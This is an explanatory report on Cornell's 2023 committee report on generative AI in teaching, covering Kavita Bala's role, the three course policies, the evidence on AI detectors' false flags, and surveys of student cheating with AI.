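# Kavita Bala and Cornell's 2023 Report on Generative AI in Education

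## What was the Cornell report, and what was Kavita Bala's part in it?

In 2023 a committee at Cornell University, in Ithaca, New York, issued a report titled *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Education and Pedagogy*. It covered the use of generative AI in teaching. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, code, images or other content on request. The committee advised instructors to adopt one of three policies on students' use of generative AI in their courses: prohibit it, allow it with attribution (students state which AI tool they used and for what), or encourage it. Kavita Bala, a computer scientist, was then dean of Cornell's computing college and has since become provost, the university's chief academic officer. According to Cornell's biography of her, she co-chaired a task force on generative AI in education.

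The account of the Cornell report here and in later sections is based on published descriptions, mainly an article in Inside Higher Ed, a news site about American universities, and not on the report's own text.

### The committee of spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Professors Reexamine Academic Policies Amid Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2023), Cornell and its professors usually publicize their academic integrity policies once, at the start of each semester, so the policies in force when ChatGPT appeared were already months old. These policies set the rules for honest student work and the procedures for handling breaches. The student newspaper also cited a survey in which 30 percent of the students polled had used ChatGPT during the 2022–23 academic year. That figure is not specific to Cornell, but it gives a rough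 idea of how quickly students began using ChatGPT while the rules stayed the same.

Three professors who spoke to the newspaper as the next academic year began had such different views that a single university-wide rule would probably not have suited them all. Magnus Fiskesjö, an anthropologist, had always set papers for students to write during the semester but no longer felt able to assign take-home work. Fiskesjö thought most students were honest but saw no way to tell whose writing was whose. Testing specialists call this a problem of assessment validity, the degree to which a grade reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Peter Katzenstein, who had taught government at Cornell for fifty years, thought it would help nobody to assume that all students will cheat. Katzenstein worked with teaching assistants on some assignments that required original writing and others that required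 students to engage with a chatbot. Matthew Evangelista, also in government, resented that Cornell had to spend its resources coping with a commercial product that, in Evangelista's view, none of them had needed or wanted.

Cornell's administration had created its committee in the spring of 2023, Inside Higher Ed reported, and gave it three goals:

- to evaluate whether AI is feasible in educational settings, what its benefits and limits are, and how it affects learning;
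- to assess the ethical implications of using it in the classroom;
- to identify good practice for building it into curricula and teaching methods, with guidelines for safe and effective use and ways to evaluate and improve that use.

The committee considered academic integrity alongside accessibility, privacy and the differences between disciplines, but catching cheats is not on the list. AI Alliance's *GenAI in Education*, a much shorter notice, has the same emphasis. It describes the work as an attempt to develop norms and to evaluate feasibility, benefits, limitations and the effect on learning outcomes (what students should know or be able to do after a course).

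The committee based its general recommendations on those goals. It advised instructors to rethink their learning outcomes, since many students will soon work in industries that use generative AI. It also advised them to teach students about the technology's faults, so that students check its output, and to state their policy openly, including what counts as a violation. It discouraged reliance on AI detectors, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

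The report came out in 2023, probably in the summer or early autumn. The committee started work that spring, and Inside Higher Ed called the report new in an undated article whose photograph is stored in a folder for September 2023. The article also said educators had grappled with ChatGPT "for the past year". It credits the report to Cornell's "Center for Teaching and Learning", apparently the office that the student newspaper calls the Center for Teaching Innovation, which advises instructors, but it makes clear that a committee created by the administration did the work.

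### Bala's role and career

Neither published account of the report names the committee's members, so the evidence for Bala's role comes from biographies. eCornell, the university's online-learning arm, describes her as "co-chair of a cross-campus task force" that was to draw up guidance on the use of generative AI in Cornell's courses. Concordia's *Kavita Bala*, a more recent biography, repeats this almost word for word, so it probably comes from the same Cornell text and adds little independent support.

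Neither biography gives the report's title or the year of the task force, but their description matches the spring 2023 committee in purpose. It does not match Cornell's separate Administrative AI Task Force, whose January 2024 report dealt with tasks such as reviewing admissions applications, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Task Force Recommends Using Artificial Intelligence in Admissions* (2024). Bala therefore probably co-chaired the committee that wrote the 2023 report. The other chair or chairs and the remaining members are unconfirmed.

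Bala co-chaired the committee, but that doesn't mean she wrote its report. The published accounts don't show who proposed the three course policies, who drafted which passage, or whether she argued for or against any of it, so the advice can only be attributed to the committee as a whole.

Bala's own research is about images. After a first degree at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Bala came to Cornell as a postdoctoral researcher in 1999 and joined the computer science faculty in 2002. Bala first worked on computer graphics, studying how to compute the way light falls in complex scenes quickly enough to be practical, and how to model difficult materials such as textiles. Bala later moved to computer vision, getting software to recognize things in pictures, including materials and styles. Bala and a doctoral student founded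 GrokStyle, a visual recognition company. IKEA built GrokStyle's technology into an augmented reality app, and Facebook bought the company in 2019, according to News India Times' *AI expert Kavita Bala named provost of Cornell University*.

Bala chaired the computer science department from 2018 to 2020, then became dean of computing and information science and the first dean of the Cornell Ann S. Bowers College of Computing and Information Science, which grew out of that faculty. As lead dean of the Cornell AI Initiative, a university-wide program launched in 2021, Bala also worked on new minors in AI and in AI in Society. This role coordinating AI across the campus, more than expertise in chatbots or teaching methods, made Bala an obvious person to ask when the administration wanted guidelines for AI in classes.

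Bala became provost on January 1, 2025, for a five-year term. The Cornell Review's *Kavita Bala Named Cornell Provost* quotes the announcement, in which the chair of Cornell's trustees praised Bala as a steward of the university's efforts "to define the role of AI at Cornell". The remark shows that the trustees counted this work among Bala's qualifications, though such announcements usually praise the appointee.

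### What Bala has said since

Bala's public appearance closest in time to the report was a talk at Ithaca College on March 21, 2024. According to the announcement, *Generative AI in Education and Research* (Hogan, 2024), the talk would cover Cornell's thinking on AI in education, research and administration, and its early experience over the previous year. The announcement contrasted the prospect of personalized learning with the worry that students would use the tools to avoid learning, and listed accuracy, bias and privacy as obstacles to near-term use. Bala may not have written this abstract, so it is better evidence of the talk's topics than of Bala's opinions on them.

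Bala spoke at greater length in an October 2025 interview with the student newspaper, The Cornell Daily Sun, published as *Kotlikoff, Bala Discuss Federal Funding, Student Detainments, AI Use*. Most of the long interview was about Cornell's dispute with the federal government over research money, and only a small part was about AI. Bala described research, education and administration as the three pillars of the Cornell AI Initiative.

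Bala distinguished research *for* AI from research *with* AI. Research for AI means improving the technology and thinking about how it should develop, which Bala thinks needs lawyers, sociologists, philosophers and designers as well as engineers. Research with AI means using it to make discoveries in other fields, such as medicine or materials.

On education, Bala talked mainly about AI literacy. She said students had taken up the technology "pretty readily", so the effort had to reach staff and faculty too, and cover ethical and socially responsible use as well as practical skill. Steve Jackson, the vice provost for academic innovation, was leading the training, and Cornell was giving grants to instructors who wanted to teach with AI. Bala mentioned historians and textile designers among them, and a class that used AI for Socratic dialogue.

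In the interview, Bala used the phrase "AI on tap, not AI on top", which adapts an old saying about experts, and credited it to the group working on education. Bala took it to mean that AI should serve the university's goals in each of the three pillars. The principle is easy to accept but settles little, because an instructor who bans AI and one who requires it can both claim to be putting the course's goals first.

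Bala then turned to the subject of the 2023 report. Academic integrity was still part of the work, which Bala described largely through questions about how to design policies, how to help instructors run their courses, and why there "might be tension" between these tools and the critical thinking that Cornell wants students to develop. The committee had answered the policy question more than two years earlier by leaving the choice to each instructor. In the interview, Bala did not withdraw that answer or propose another, and did not say how often the tools weaken students' thinking. The passage suggests that the provost did not consider the matter closed, though it would be a stretch to read it as criticism of the report.

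Bala was more definite about administration. An AI innovation lab worked with offices across the campus on between 30 and 60 projects to cut tasks from hours a day to minutes. Bala called this an important part of how Cornell would restructure itself, at a time when every unit was taking budget cuts.

In January 2026 Bala appeared on Heterodox Out Loud, a podcast by Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes open inquiry and diversity of viewpoint in universities. According to the description of the episode, *The University in the Age of AI* (2026), Bala argues that universities must defend their mission of seeking truth while rethinking how they teach, do research and deal with the public. The description calls technology a "two-sided coin" and states that universities need to bring the sciences and the humanities together to handle problems such as algorithmic bias and public distrust. The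 podcast's summary is about universities as a whole more than individual courses.

### The Committee on the Future of the American University

By then Bala, as provost, had set up a second committee whose remit included AI. The Committee on the Future of the American University began work in autumn 2025 with 18 professors. Four of them, Ariel Avgar, Phoebe Sengers, Praveen Sethupathy and Adam Smith, co-chair it with Bala, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Forms ‘Committee on the Future of the American University’* (2025). In an email to the campus, Bala gave three reasons for the committee: a loss of public trust in higher education, the erosion of the long-standing compact between universities and the federal government, and rapid technological change. In the October interview, Bala called the group a think tank and spoke of the next 50 years.

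AI comes up most directly in the committee's brief on undergraduate education. The official description includes the question of how Cornell can embrace the changes that AI brings while keeping its commitment to "the power of reading and writing, dialogue, human ingenuity, and critical thought". Bala had raised the same tension in the interview, and here it is a question for the whole institution.

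Sengers, one of the co-chairs and a professor of information science and of science and technology studies, has written about the subject at more length than Bala has. In *We Must Expand the Timeline of AI in Higher Education* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2025), Sengers argued that generative AI belongs to a long series of digital technologies, from the calculator to social media, that had already changed how students read, concentrate and tolerate discomfort. Sengers wanted Cornell to decide first which skills and forms of character it means to develop, and then choose technology accordingly. This is close to the 2023 committee's advice to rethink learning outcomes, but on a much larger scale. Sengers also argued that AI's effects are not fixed in advance, and that universities could design and use it differently from companies because they have different incentives. The column cites no studies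 for its claims about students' reading and attention, and Bala did not sign it.

On March 11, 2026, Bala told Cornell's Faculty Senate that the committee would soon start on its recommendations and would release a final report over the summer or at the start of the autumn semester (The Cornell Daily Sun, *Kotlikoff, Bala Update Faculty Senate on Resilient Cornell, Student Code of Conduct*). Gilly Leshed, an information scientist, objected that tenured faculty made up most of the committee. Bala replied that its subcommittees had members from the broader community.

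In April the committee released preliminary documents and asked for comments in its own column in The Cornell Daily Sun, *Seeking Feedback on Our Future* (2026). Cornell Class of 1974's summary for alumni, *The Future of the American University*, lists the draft's four academic commitments: to foster discovery, creativity and innovation, to enable lifelong learning, to promote pluralism, and to cultivate judgment. AI appears in the draft as one of the pressures on the university, but the four commitments, as summarized for alumni, don't mention it. The 2023 report would be more helpful to an instructor looking for a rule about chatbots. As of early December 2026, publication of the final version has not been confirmed.

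## What are the three course policies, and how should an instructor choose?

The Cornell committee proposed three course policies: prohibit AI, allow it with attribution, or encourage it. It also made three general recommendations, which give instructors some grounds for choosing a policy.

### The three recommendations

The first recommendation, to rethink learning outcomes, meant prioritizing higher-level objectives, critical thinking and the skills students will need in their careers, according to Inside Higher Ed. The second was to teach students about the technology's faults and ethical problems. The third was to set explicit rules, which should cover violations, when students may use AI, how to attribute its help and how to check its output.

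The second recommendation addressed a problem that Cornell staff had already encountered. Magnus Fiskesjö, the anthropologist who stopped assigning take-home papers, told *The Cornell Daily Sun* in 2023 that ChatGPT had twice invented articles from *The Guardian*, misleading a researcher in one case and a student in the other. Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) still listed fabricated information among the tools' regular faults.

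The first recommendation is harder to apply than it sounds because higher-level skills depend on basic ones that AI can easily imitate. A student who cannot write a sound argument will struggle to judge one written by a chatbot. The Brown committee similarly wrote that students need fluency in the key knowledge and skills of their field to evaluate AI output. Some courses therefore have to teach the basics without AI, even if their graduates will use it every day.

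### When to prohibit AI

The Cornell committee saw the greatest risk to academic integrity in assignments meant to develop a skill, such as problem sets and research essays. The value of these assignments is mostly in the practice, which students lose if generative AI does the work.

A State University of New York (SUNY) guide quotes the sample statement that Cornell's Center for Teaching Innovation offers for such courses. The statement bans AI so that students master the course's foundational concepts and skills, and adds that appropriate use of AI will probably be part of their other courses. This wording comes from the center's website and may differ from the 2023 report's.

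The committee also wanted instructors who ban AI to explain why students must do the work unaided to reach the learning outcome, why that outcome matters for their academic and personal growth, and how violations harm the student and the academic community. Since the committee advised against relying on AI detectors, a ban on AI in take-home work depends heavily on students accepting the reasons for it.

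Many students may be willing to listen. Of the 147 undergraduates who answered the Brown committee's feedback form in October 2025, 88 percent were concerned about AI's effect on their learning. Even among undergraduates who used AI daily, 78 percent worried that it would reduce their long-term learning. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures can't be generalized to all Brown students. Most of the daily users were worried but used AI anyway, so a good explanation may not be enough.

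An instructor who bans generative AI also needs to define what the ban covers, because software companies now build the technology into word processors and library search tools. The Brown committee advised instructors with a "no AI" policy to give specific guidance on such products. Otherwise, a student who accepts a word processor's suggested rewrite may break the rule without knowing it.

### When to allow or encourage it

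In support of permitting AI, the Cornell committee argued that many students will use it after they graduate, so a university should teach productive and ethical uses. The committee suggested that students use AI to plan, outline and edit their writing, and to get individual feedback. It expected guided use to reduce plagiarism and make students' writing more original, but Inside Higher Ed's account includes no evidence for this.

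In technical courses, students could use AI to write code to analyze data and draw charts. In programming courses, they could have it check their code, build small supporting tools or explain in plain words what a piece of code does.

The committee warned that generative AI can "hallucinate", producing false statements or circular reasoning that look sound, and that students can rely on it so heavily that they never learn to write working code that others can understand and update. It therefore recommended using AI as a tutor, not as the sole author of a program. More accurate models hallucinate less, but they probably don't reduce the danger of overreliance, because students have less reason to study code that already runs.

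The committee also thought AI could support students with disabilities, particularly those who have difficulty with cognitive processing. But when the Brown committee reviewed the research, it found few studies of how students with disabilities use these tools and even fewer on whether particular approaches help particular learners. An instructor has good reason to consider these students before banning AI, but can't assume that a chatbot will help them.

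The boundary between "allow with attribution" and "encourage" is less clear. Inside Higher Ed names three policies but describes only two approaches, prohibition and responsible use. The Brown committee, which cites the Cornell report, summarizes the options at Cornell and the University of Michigan together as no use, limited use with attribution, and fully leveraged use. That summary suggests the two policies differ in how much AI students may use, but it doesn't establish whether Cornell's "encourage" policy also called for attribution or allowed instructors to make AI use compulsory.

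Other universities distinguish between allowing and encouraging AI in different ways. Tennessee Tech's *AI Syllabus Statements* include an open-use policy that both encourages AI and requires attribution. St. John Fisher University, in Rochester, New York, had instructors choose between "permitted", where each student decides whether to use AI, and "required", where the instructor expects students to use it and helps them do so. A practical reading of Cornell's scheme is that an instructor who allows AI leaves the decision to the student, while one who encourages it builds it into the work. Attribution makes sense in both cases.

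### One essay under each policy

The following example is not from the Cornell report. A first-year history course assigns a 1,500-word essay on whether the Erie Canal made New York City the country's leading port. The instructor supplies letters, toll records and newspaper articles.

| | Prohibit | Allow with attribution | Encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the student may do** | Plan, write and revise without generative AI; an ordinary spelling checker is fine | Ask a chatbot to comment on an outline or edit a draft, but write every paragraph | Have a chatbot answer the question, check its essay against the sources, then write a better one |
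| **What the student must declare** | Nothing about AI, but the student hands in notes and a first draft | Which tool the student used and for what, at the top of the essay | The tool, the prompts and the chatbot's essay, with a list of its errors |
| **What the grade depends on** | Argument, use of sources and prose | Argument and use of sources, with little weight on polish | The accuracy of the corrections and the improvement on the chatbot's essay |

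Grades on the same essay question measure different abilities under the three policies. Under the second policy, clear prose is weak evidence of how well the student writes, so the instructor should give it less weight. Allowing AI help with the outline of a history essay concedes more than it seems to, because much of the argument is in the outline. An instructor who mainly wants to teach argument could allow AI for editing but not for outlining, while a composition teacher might do the opposite.

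The third policy tests whether students can find errors, which they can do only if they have read the sources. Some students may refuse to use AI on principle. The Brown committee recommended that instructors state any AI requirement in the syllabus and in class, so that those students can choose another course.

The declaration can be a single sentence. SUNY Brockport's *Syllabus Statements* gives model wording in which the student names the tool and its purpose, for instance that ChatGPT helped to develop an outline. Instructors still need to show students how to write one. In a September 2026 survey of 31 Brandeis University students, 58 percent were only slightly or not at all confident about acknowledging AI use, according to The Justice's *As Brandeis clarifies its generative AI policies, some questions remain among students* (2026). Even clear instructions have limits, since many students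 skip required declarations.

### Choosing by learning outcome

The example suggests that instructors start by writing down what students should be able to do by the end of the course. They can then forbid uses of AI that would do those things for students or hide whether students can do them. They can allow other uses, and encourage those that help students practice.

Brown has built a simple web tool around this procedure. According to Brown University's *Example AI Policy Statements*, its staff used Google's Gemini to generate 114 learning outcomes for courses across the disciplines, and then list uses of AI that would undermine those outcomes or make them impossible to assess. The committee added to the results, and the tool offers 18 prohibitions, including a complete ban, and 19 permitted uses. An instructor ticks boxes and receives a draft policy to edit. The lists can help an instructor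 think through a policy, but they came largely from a chatbot, and the page reports no test of whether the permitted uses improve learning.

How the course is graded matters too. Hadas Ritz, who teaches mechanical and aerospace engineering at Cornell, encourages students to use any sources they like for homework because in-person exams make up most of the grade, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *AI Won’t Replace the University* (2025). Homework in such a course is practice, so students who let AI do it mostly harm their own preparation. It would be reckless to use the same rule in a course graded only on take-home essays.

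A single policy for a whole course is often too blunt. *From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) followed St. John Fisher's scheme through more than 3,300 syllabi over five semesters. In the first year, instructors had to pick one category per course. Many wanted finer distinctions, so from autumn 2024 the university had them set rules for each assignment.

Complete bans fell from 57 percent of syllabi in autumn 2023 to less than a quarter in autumn 2025, but the share that prohibited AI for at least some work barely changed, from 57 to 59 percent. Much of the apparent growth in acceptance of AI therefore comes from instructors narrowing their bans to the assignments that need them. The Cornell committee asked for clear expectations for assignments as well as for classes, so an instructor can choose among its three policies for each assignment as well as for the whole course.

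### The case for leaving the choice to instructors

The main argument for instructor choice is that courses teach different things. Allowing AI-written code may suit a data analysis course, where students may need it to get to the interesting questions, but it could keep students in an introductory programming course from learning to program. The same instructor may want different rules in different courses. Michael Littman, Brown's associate provost for AI and co-chair of its committee, said in an interview with Brown University (2026) that it was really hard to have one campus-wide policy on which uses are appropriate in which class. Littman and Brown's provost, Francis Doyle, also defended instructor choice as a matter of academic freedom.

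A committee at MIT (2026) reached a position similar to Cornell's. It adopted "No one size fits all" as one of its eight principles and offered sample policies for unrestricted, limited, required and prohibited use. But it also reported that MIT's students were confused and concerned about a lack of clarity, consistency and justification in the rules, both within a subject and across the curriculum.

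That confusion is the main drawback of instructor choice. A student taking four or five courses may have to remember a different set of rules for each, and something that earns praise in one class can be misconduct in another. In the Brandeis survey, 77 percent said that AI policies differed across their courses. In The Brown Daily Herald's *University report finds split AI adoption patterns, concerns of risks*, Brown undergraduate Nick Burleson said that some teachers were strict, others allowed a little AI, and "nobody has a clue of what to do".

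Chowdhury and Khan (2026), in *Evaluation in the Age of AI*, go further and argue that inconsistency may itself be an ethical harm. They say it makes acting in good faith harder for students, burdens instructors with extra decisions and may lead to unequal enforcement. They focus mainly on differences between universities, but the argument applies at least as well to differences between classes. Their own survey had only 20 respondents and did not measure these harms, so this remains an argument rather than a finding.

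Different rules are easier to defend when each has a stated reason. A student can understand why a writing seminar and a statistics course treat AI differently, but opposite rules in two sections of the same course are much harder to justify. In that case, the department could reasonably set one policy for both.

### When instructors state no rule

Leaving the policy to instructors fails more clearly when they don't choose one. The Brown committee examined almost 3,000 syllabi from 2023–24 and 2024–25, the two academic years after Cornell's committee began its work. Three master's students did the review, using a language model on a local computer to help sort the policies. Only a quarter of courses in the first year, and a third in the second, discussed an AI policy at all. Littman's summary was that more than half of the syllabi didn't mention AI, which if anything understates the share.

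Some of those instructors may have explained their rules in class or on assignment sheets. The committee also thought the share of syllabi with a policy had probably risen since. More than three-quarters of the faculty who answered its 2025 feedback form said they had a course policy, but the committee cautioned that people with settled views on AI were more likely to respond. The syllabi are better evidence than the form of what students had in writing.

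An instructor who dislikes AI but says nothing about it may have less protection than one who allows it within stated limits. Littman said it was really difficult to hold students to a standard that nobody had spelled out. The University of Rochester's *Developing Clear Course GenAI Policies* warns instructors that an academic honesty board may clear a student if its members cannot understand the instructor's expectations.

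St. John Fisher required instructors to put an AI policy in every syllabus but let them decide what students could do, and its experience suggests that this approach can fix much of the problem. In autumn 2023, 107 of 657 course sections, or about 16 percent, had no AI policy. Two years later, only 23 syllabi had none, less than 3 percent of those collected. The comparison with Brown is rough because Fisher is a small university and Brown is a large research institution, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Cornell's advice to state a rule works much better as a requirement.

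### A baseline for the whole university

Another remedy is a default that applies wherever an instructor has set no rule. Brandeis expects instructors to state a policy for each course and prohibits generative AI if they don't. The default helps only if students know about it, and in the survey by The Justice, just 42 percent of the 31 respondents, about 13 people, correctly identified it. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that many students may not know the default. Undergraduate colleges at Yeshiva University instead require disclosure of any AI use in all courses and let instructors decide how AI fits into their own.

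In July 2026 the Brown committee proposed a baseline that departments could adjust and instructors could override. It suggested starting by treating help from AI like help from another person. For example, a classmate may quiz a student on the material, and a roommate may point out confusing passages in a term paper, but a student may not pay a service to solve a problem on a take-home exam.

The analogy is easy to remember, but it can conflict with Cornell's advice. The Brown committee considered a custom outline from a professor at another university unacceptable, while the Cornell committee listed outlining among the responsible uses of AI. Even with a baseline, then, instructors would still have to make decisions about ordinary assignments.

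Brown is still considering the proposal. Doyle appointed an expanded committee to write sample policies for the autumn 2026 semester, ranging from "no AI" to full integration. Brown University's *Committees and Reports* lists a campus-wide discussion that semester on whether to adopt a baseline and what form it should take. In August, Doyle said that faculty had "full agency to establish their policy".

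## What did it advise on cheating and assessment, and has that advice held up?

The Cornell committee advised instructors not to rely on AI detectors, such as Turnitin's, to check compliance with whichever of the three course policies they chose. According to Inside Higher Ed, the committee thought these tools, which use statistical analysis, could lead to unfair accusations and damage trust between instructors and students.

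The committee suggested changing the assigned work instead. An instructor who prohibits AI could set timed oral or written exams, or have students write essays in class. Instructors could also make assignments more specific to the course content. It added that anyone moving work into the classroom should consider how to accommodate students whom the change might disadvantage, such as those with disabilities and English language learners.

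The committee also discouraged "use of GAI (generative AI) for student assessment." The published accounts, including Inside Higher Ed's, don't make clear what this means, but the committee most likely meant that instructors should not grade with AI. The phrase appears in the same sentence as detectors, which instructors would also use on students' work, and a ban on students using AI in any assessed work would contradict two of the three course policies. If so, the committee distinguished grading from feedback, since it listed individual feedback on writing among the responsible uses of AI.

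### How a detector accuses an honest student

An AI detector estimates how closely the features of a text match those of AI writing, without looking up where the text came from. Many early detectors used perplexity, roughly how hard it is for a language model to predict each next word. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so these detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI. But people write predictably too, especially in a second language or in a genre full of stock phrases.

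The detector turns its measurements into a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which a text counts as AI-written. A lower cutoff catches more AI text but also flags more honest students. Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that a detector, unlike a plagiarism checker, cannot cite evidence for its verdict. It gives only a label or a number, so the student has no copied passage to dispute.

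Even a detector with a modest error rate can wrongly flag many students, because most of the essays it checks may be the students' own work. Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays and a detector catches 80 percent of the AI-written ones. The table shows the results for three sets of invented numbers.

| Share of essays written by AI | Human essays wrongly flagged | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of all flags that are wrong |
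|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 800 | 450 | 36% |
| 2% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 75% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 800 | 9 | 1% |

In the top row, the detector wrongly flags only one human essay in 20, yet more than a third of the students it flags are innocent. The share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*], where *b* is the share of essays that AI wrote, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of human essays that it flags. An instructor can look up a vendor's claims about *s* and *f*, but rarely knows *b*.

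Cornell's Center for Teaching Innovation gave instructors a blunter version of the committee's advice in two webinars in early August 2023. Kim Benowski, an instructional designer at the center, told them, "Please avoid detection tools." Benowski said that the center did not want to risk accusing anyone falsely and that detection would get harder as AI improved. The center also presented a Cornell study which found that students could easily get around detectors and that the detectors flagged original work, The Cornell Daily Sun reported.

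Other evidence from 2023 supported the warning. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam. The detectors classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. The number of false flags fell when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, so students could have used AI to make their own writing look more human to the detectors.

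### What newer detectors can and can't do

The best commercial detectors are now much better than those of 2023, at least at not flagging human writing as AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, proposed that institutions set a "policy cap", the highest rate of false flags they will tolerate, and compare detectors under it. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5 percent without losing accuracy. The choice of tool matters a great deal, because open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 percent of human text, according to BFI's research brief on the study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). The researchers also warned that the field changes quickly, according to Chicago Booth.

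Detectors also did well in a study of real applicants. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran two detectors on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. Applicants in the first three admissions cycles had almost no chance to use ChatGPT, so nearly every flag on their essays was a mistake. GPTZero gave its high-confidence "AI written" verdict to 0.1 to 0.3 percent of these essays, and Pangram flagged at most 0.1 percent. The researchers found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones, in contrast to the 2023 result.

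These rates are close to the bottom row of the table, where about one flag in a hundred is wrong. But the risk of a false flag grows with the number of essays a student submits. Each applicant submitted about five, and GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.5 to 1.4 percent of applicants. A student who writes 40 essays over a degree, each with a 0.1 percent risk, has about a 4 percent chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, since a student whose style resembles AI runs a higher risk on every essay.

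Both detectors can also label text "mixed," meaning partly human and partly AI. When Isley and colleagues counted mixed labels as AI use, Pangram wrongly flagged between 6 and 12 percent of the early applicants. An instructor who allows some AI use but not a full AI draft would need the mixed label to be reliable.

Detector makers can reduce false accusations by letting more AI text through. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. It missed 26.5 percent of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2 percent in the health sciences, and the miss rate depended strongly on which version of a language model did the rewriting. An unflagged essay is therefore weak evidence that a student wrote it without AI.

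The most serious remaining problem is that detectors can flag students who use AI with permission. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini improve the prose of 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After the rewrite, Pangram flagged 64 percent of these older abstracts and 80 percent of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. When the team ran the AI-produced texts through a "humanizer", software that disguises AI writing, the detectors caught fewer than 4 percent.

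A student who openly has a chatbot polish an essay may thus look guiltier than one who has it write the whole essay and then disguises this. The experiment overstates the danger for light editing, because the prompt asked Gemini for a real rewrite, not just corrected grammar. Published abstracts also differ from student essays. Still, even a perfect detector could show only that AI had shaped the wording, not whose ideas the essay contains or whether the instructor had allowed the help.

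The evidence on other groups of students is thinner. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector and found that it flagged 1.9 percent of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5 percent from general forums. OpenAI released that detector in 2019 to recognize a much older model, so the result doesn't prove that current tools are biased, but it is a reason to test them on autistic students' work. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers of Czech wrote less predictably than native speakers, the reverse of the pattern in English, so the bias against non-native writers may not apply to every language.

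Avoiding detectors doesn't stop instructors from suspecting students. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge which of 100 essays AI had written. The officers would have rated an AI essay as more suspicious than a human one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This figure is approximate because the researchers had to rely on GPTZero to determine which essays were AI-written. The officers also gave lower quality ratings to essays they believed were AI-written. An instructor who refuses to use a detector but marks down prose that "sounds like ChatGPT" may treat students less fairly than one who relies on the software.

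The committee's advice not to *rely* on detectors therefore still looks right. The strongest reason for it used to be frequent false accusations; now it is that detectors miss cases and confuse permitted help with forbidden help. Benowski's stricter advice to avoid them altogether is more open to dispute. The University of Chicago's *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* lets instructors use Pangram as one source of supporting information in a transparent, human-led process. MIT's committee agreed with Cornell in August 2026, advising instructors not to rely on detection software because it can discriminate against neurodivergent students and non-native English speakers, Higher Ed Dive reported. The newer studies support that reason less than the older ones did.

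Most institutions that have taken a position on AI detectors agree with Cornell. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 55 policy documents from universities, publishers and other bodies. Of the 23 that take a position on detectors, 16 reject them, five accept a detector's result only as an indicator, one relies on supervised or locked-down conditions, and one, from United Arab Emirates University, requires instructors to use detectors. The other 32 don't mention the subject.

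These counts describe Ansari's sample and not universities in general. Nearly half of the documents are British, nine come from King's College London alone, and about ten are publishers' policies for authors. A language model proposed the coding, and Ansari was the only person who checked it. The review's case against detectors also relies heavily on two tests from 2023, so universities may agree partly because of evidence that newer tools have made outdated.

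### How much cheating is there to find?

Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley, Smirnov and Kizilcec surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American research universities in the 2023–24 academic year and published the results in *Science* in May 2026. About two-thirds of the students used generative AI, and 37 percent used it at least monthly.

Students may not admit to cheating, so the researchers used a method called list randomization. In a typical version, half of the students, chosen at random, see a list of four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same list plus a fifth statement about cheating with AI. If the average count is 2.00 in one group and 2.09 in the other, about 9 percent of students have cheated, though no individual has confessed to anything. (These averages and the number of statements are only an illustration.)

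The researchers' actual estimate was also 9 percent. Accounts differ on whether that means 9 percent of all students or of those who used AI. Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for UC Berkeley, gives it as a share of AI users, which would be about 6 percent of all students. Among daily users, 26 percent cheated, compared with 7 percent of monthly users. Chirikov said the survey couldn't show whether frequent use leads students to cheat or students inclined to cheat use AI more.

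Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell of Arizona State University criticized the study in Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026). They argued that data from before the reasoning models of late 2024 were already obsolete as a guide to teaching or policy. They also thought the survey question was too narrow. It asked whether students had submitted AI-generated content as their own work, knowing that this might not be allowed, so it didn't cover using a chatbot to answer a multiple-choice question. Biology's low figure of 5 percent might therefore reflect the kinds of assignments biologists set more than their students' honesty.

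That is a good reason to distrust the comparisons between disciplines. Both objections are also reasons to think 9 percent is too low for today. Chirikov largely agreed, calling the estimate conservative and saying the survey felt "from a past life already". Isley and colleagues' figures for 2025 are much higher. GPTZero flagged 29 percent of admissions essays, and 56 percent of applicants had at least one flagged essay, although all had signed a statement that they had not used AI. Applicants to one master's program aren't typical undergraduates, but signing the statement did little to stop them from using AI.

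### What supervised work shows

Besides catching cheats, exams and in-class essays help restore the validity of assessment. Ansari follows Dawson and colleagues in arguing that validity matters more than cheating. If a chatbot can produce the essay, a good grade is weak evidence of the student's ability, even if the course didn't prohibit using one.

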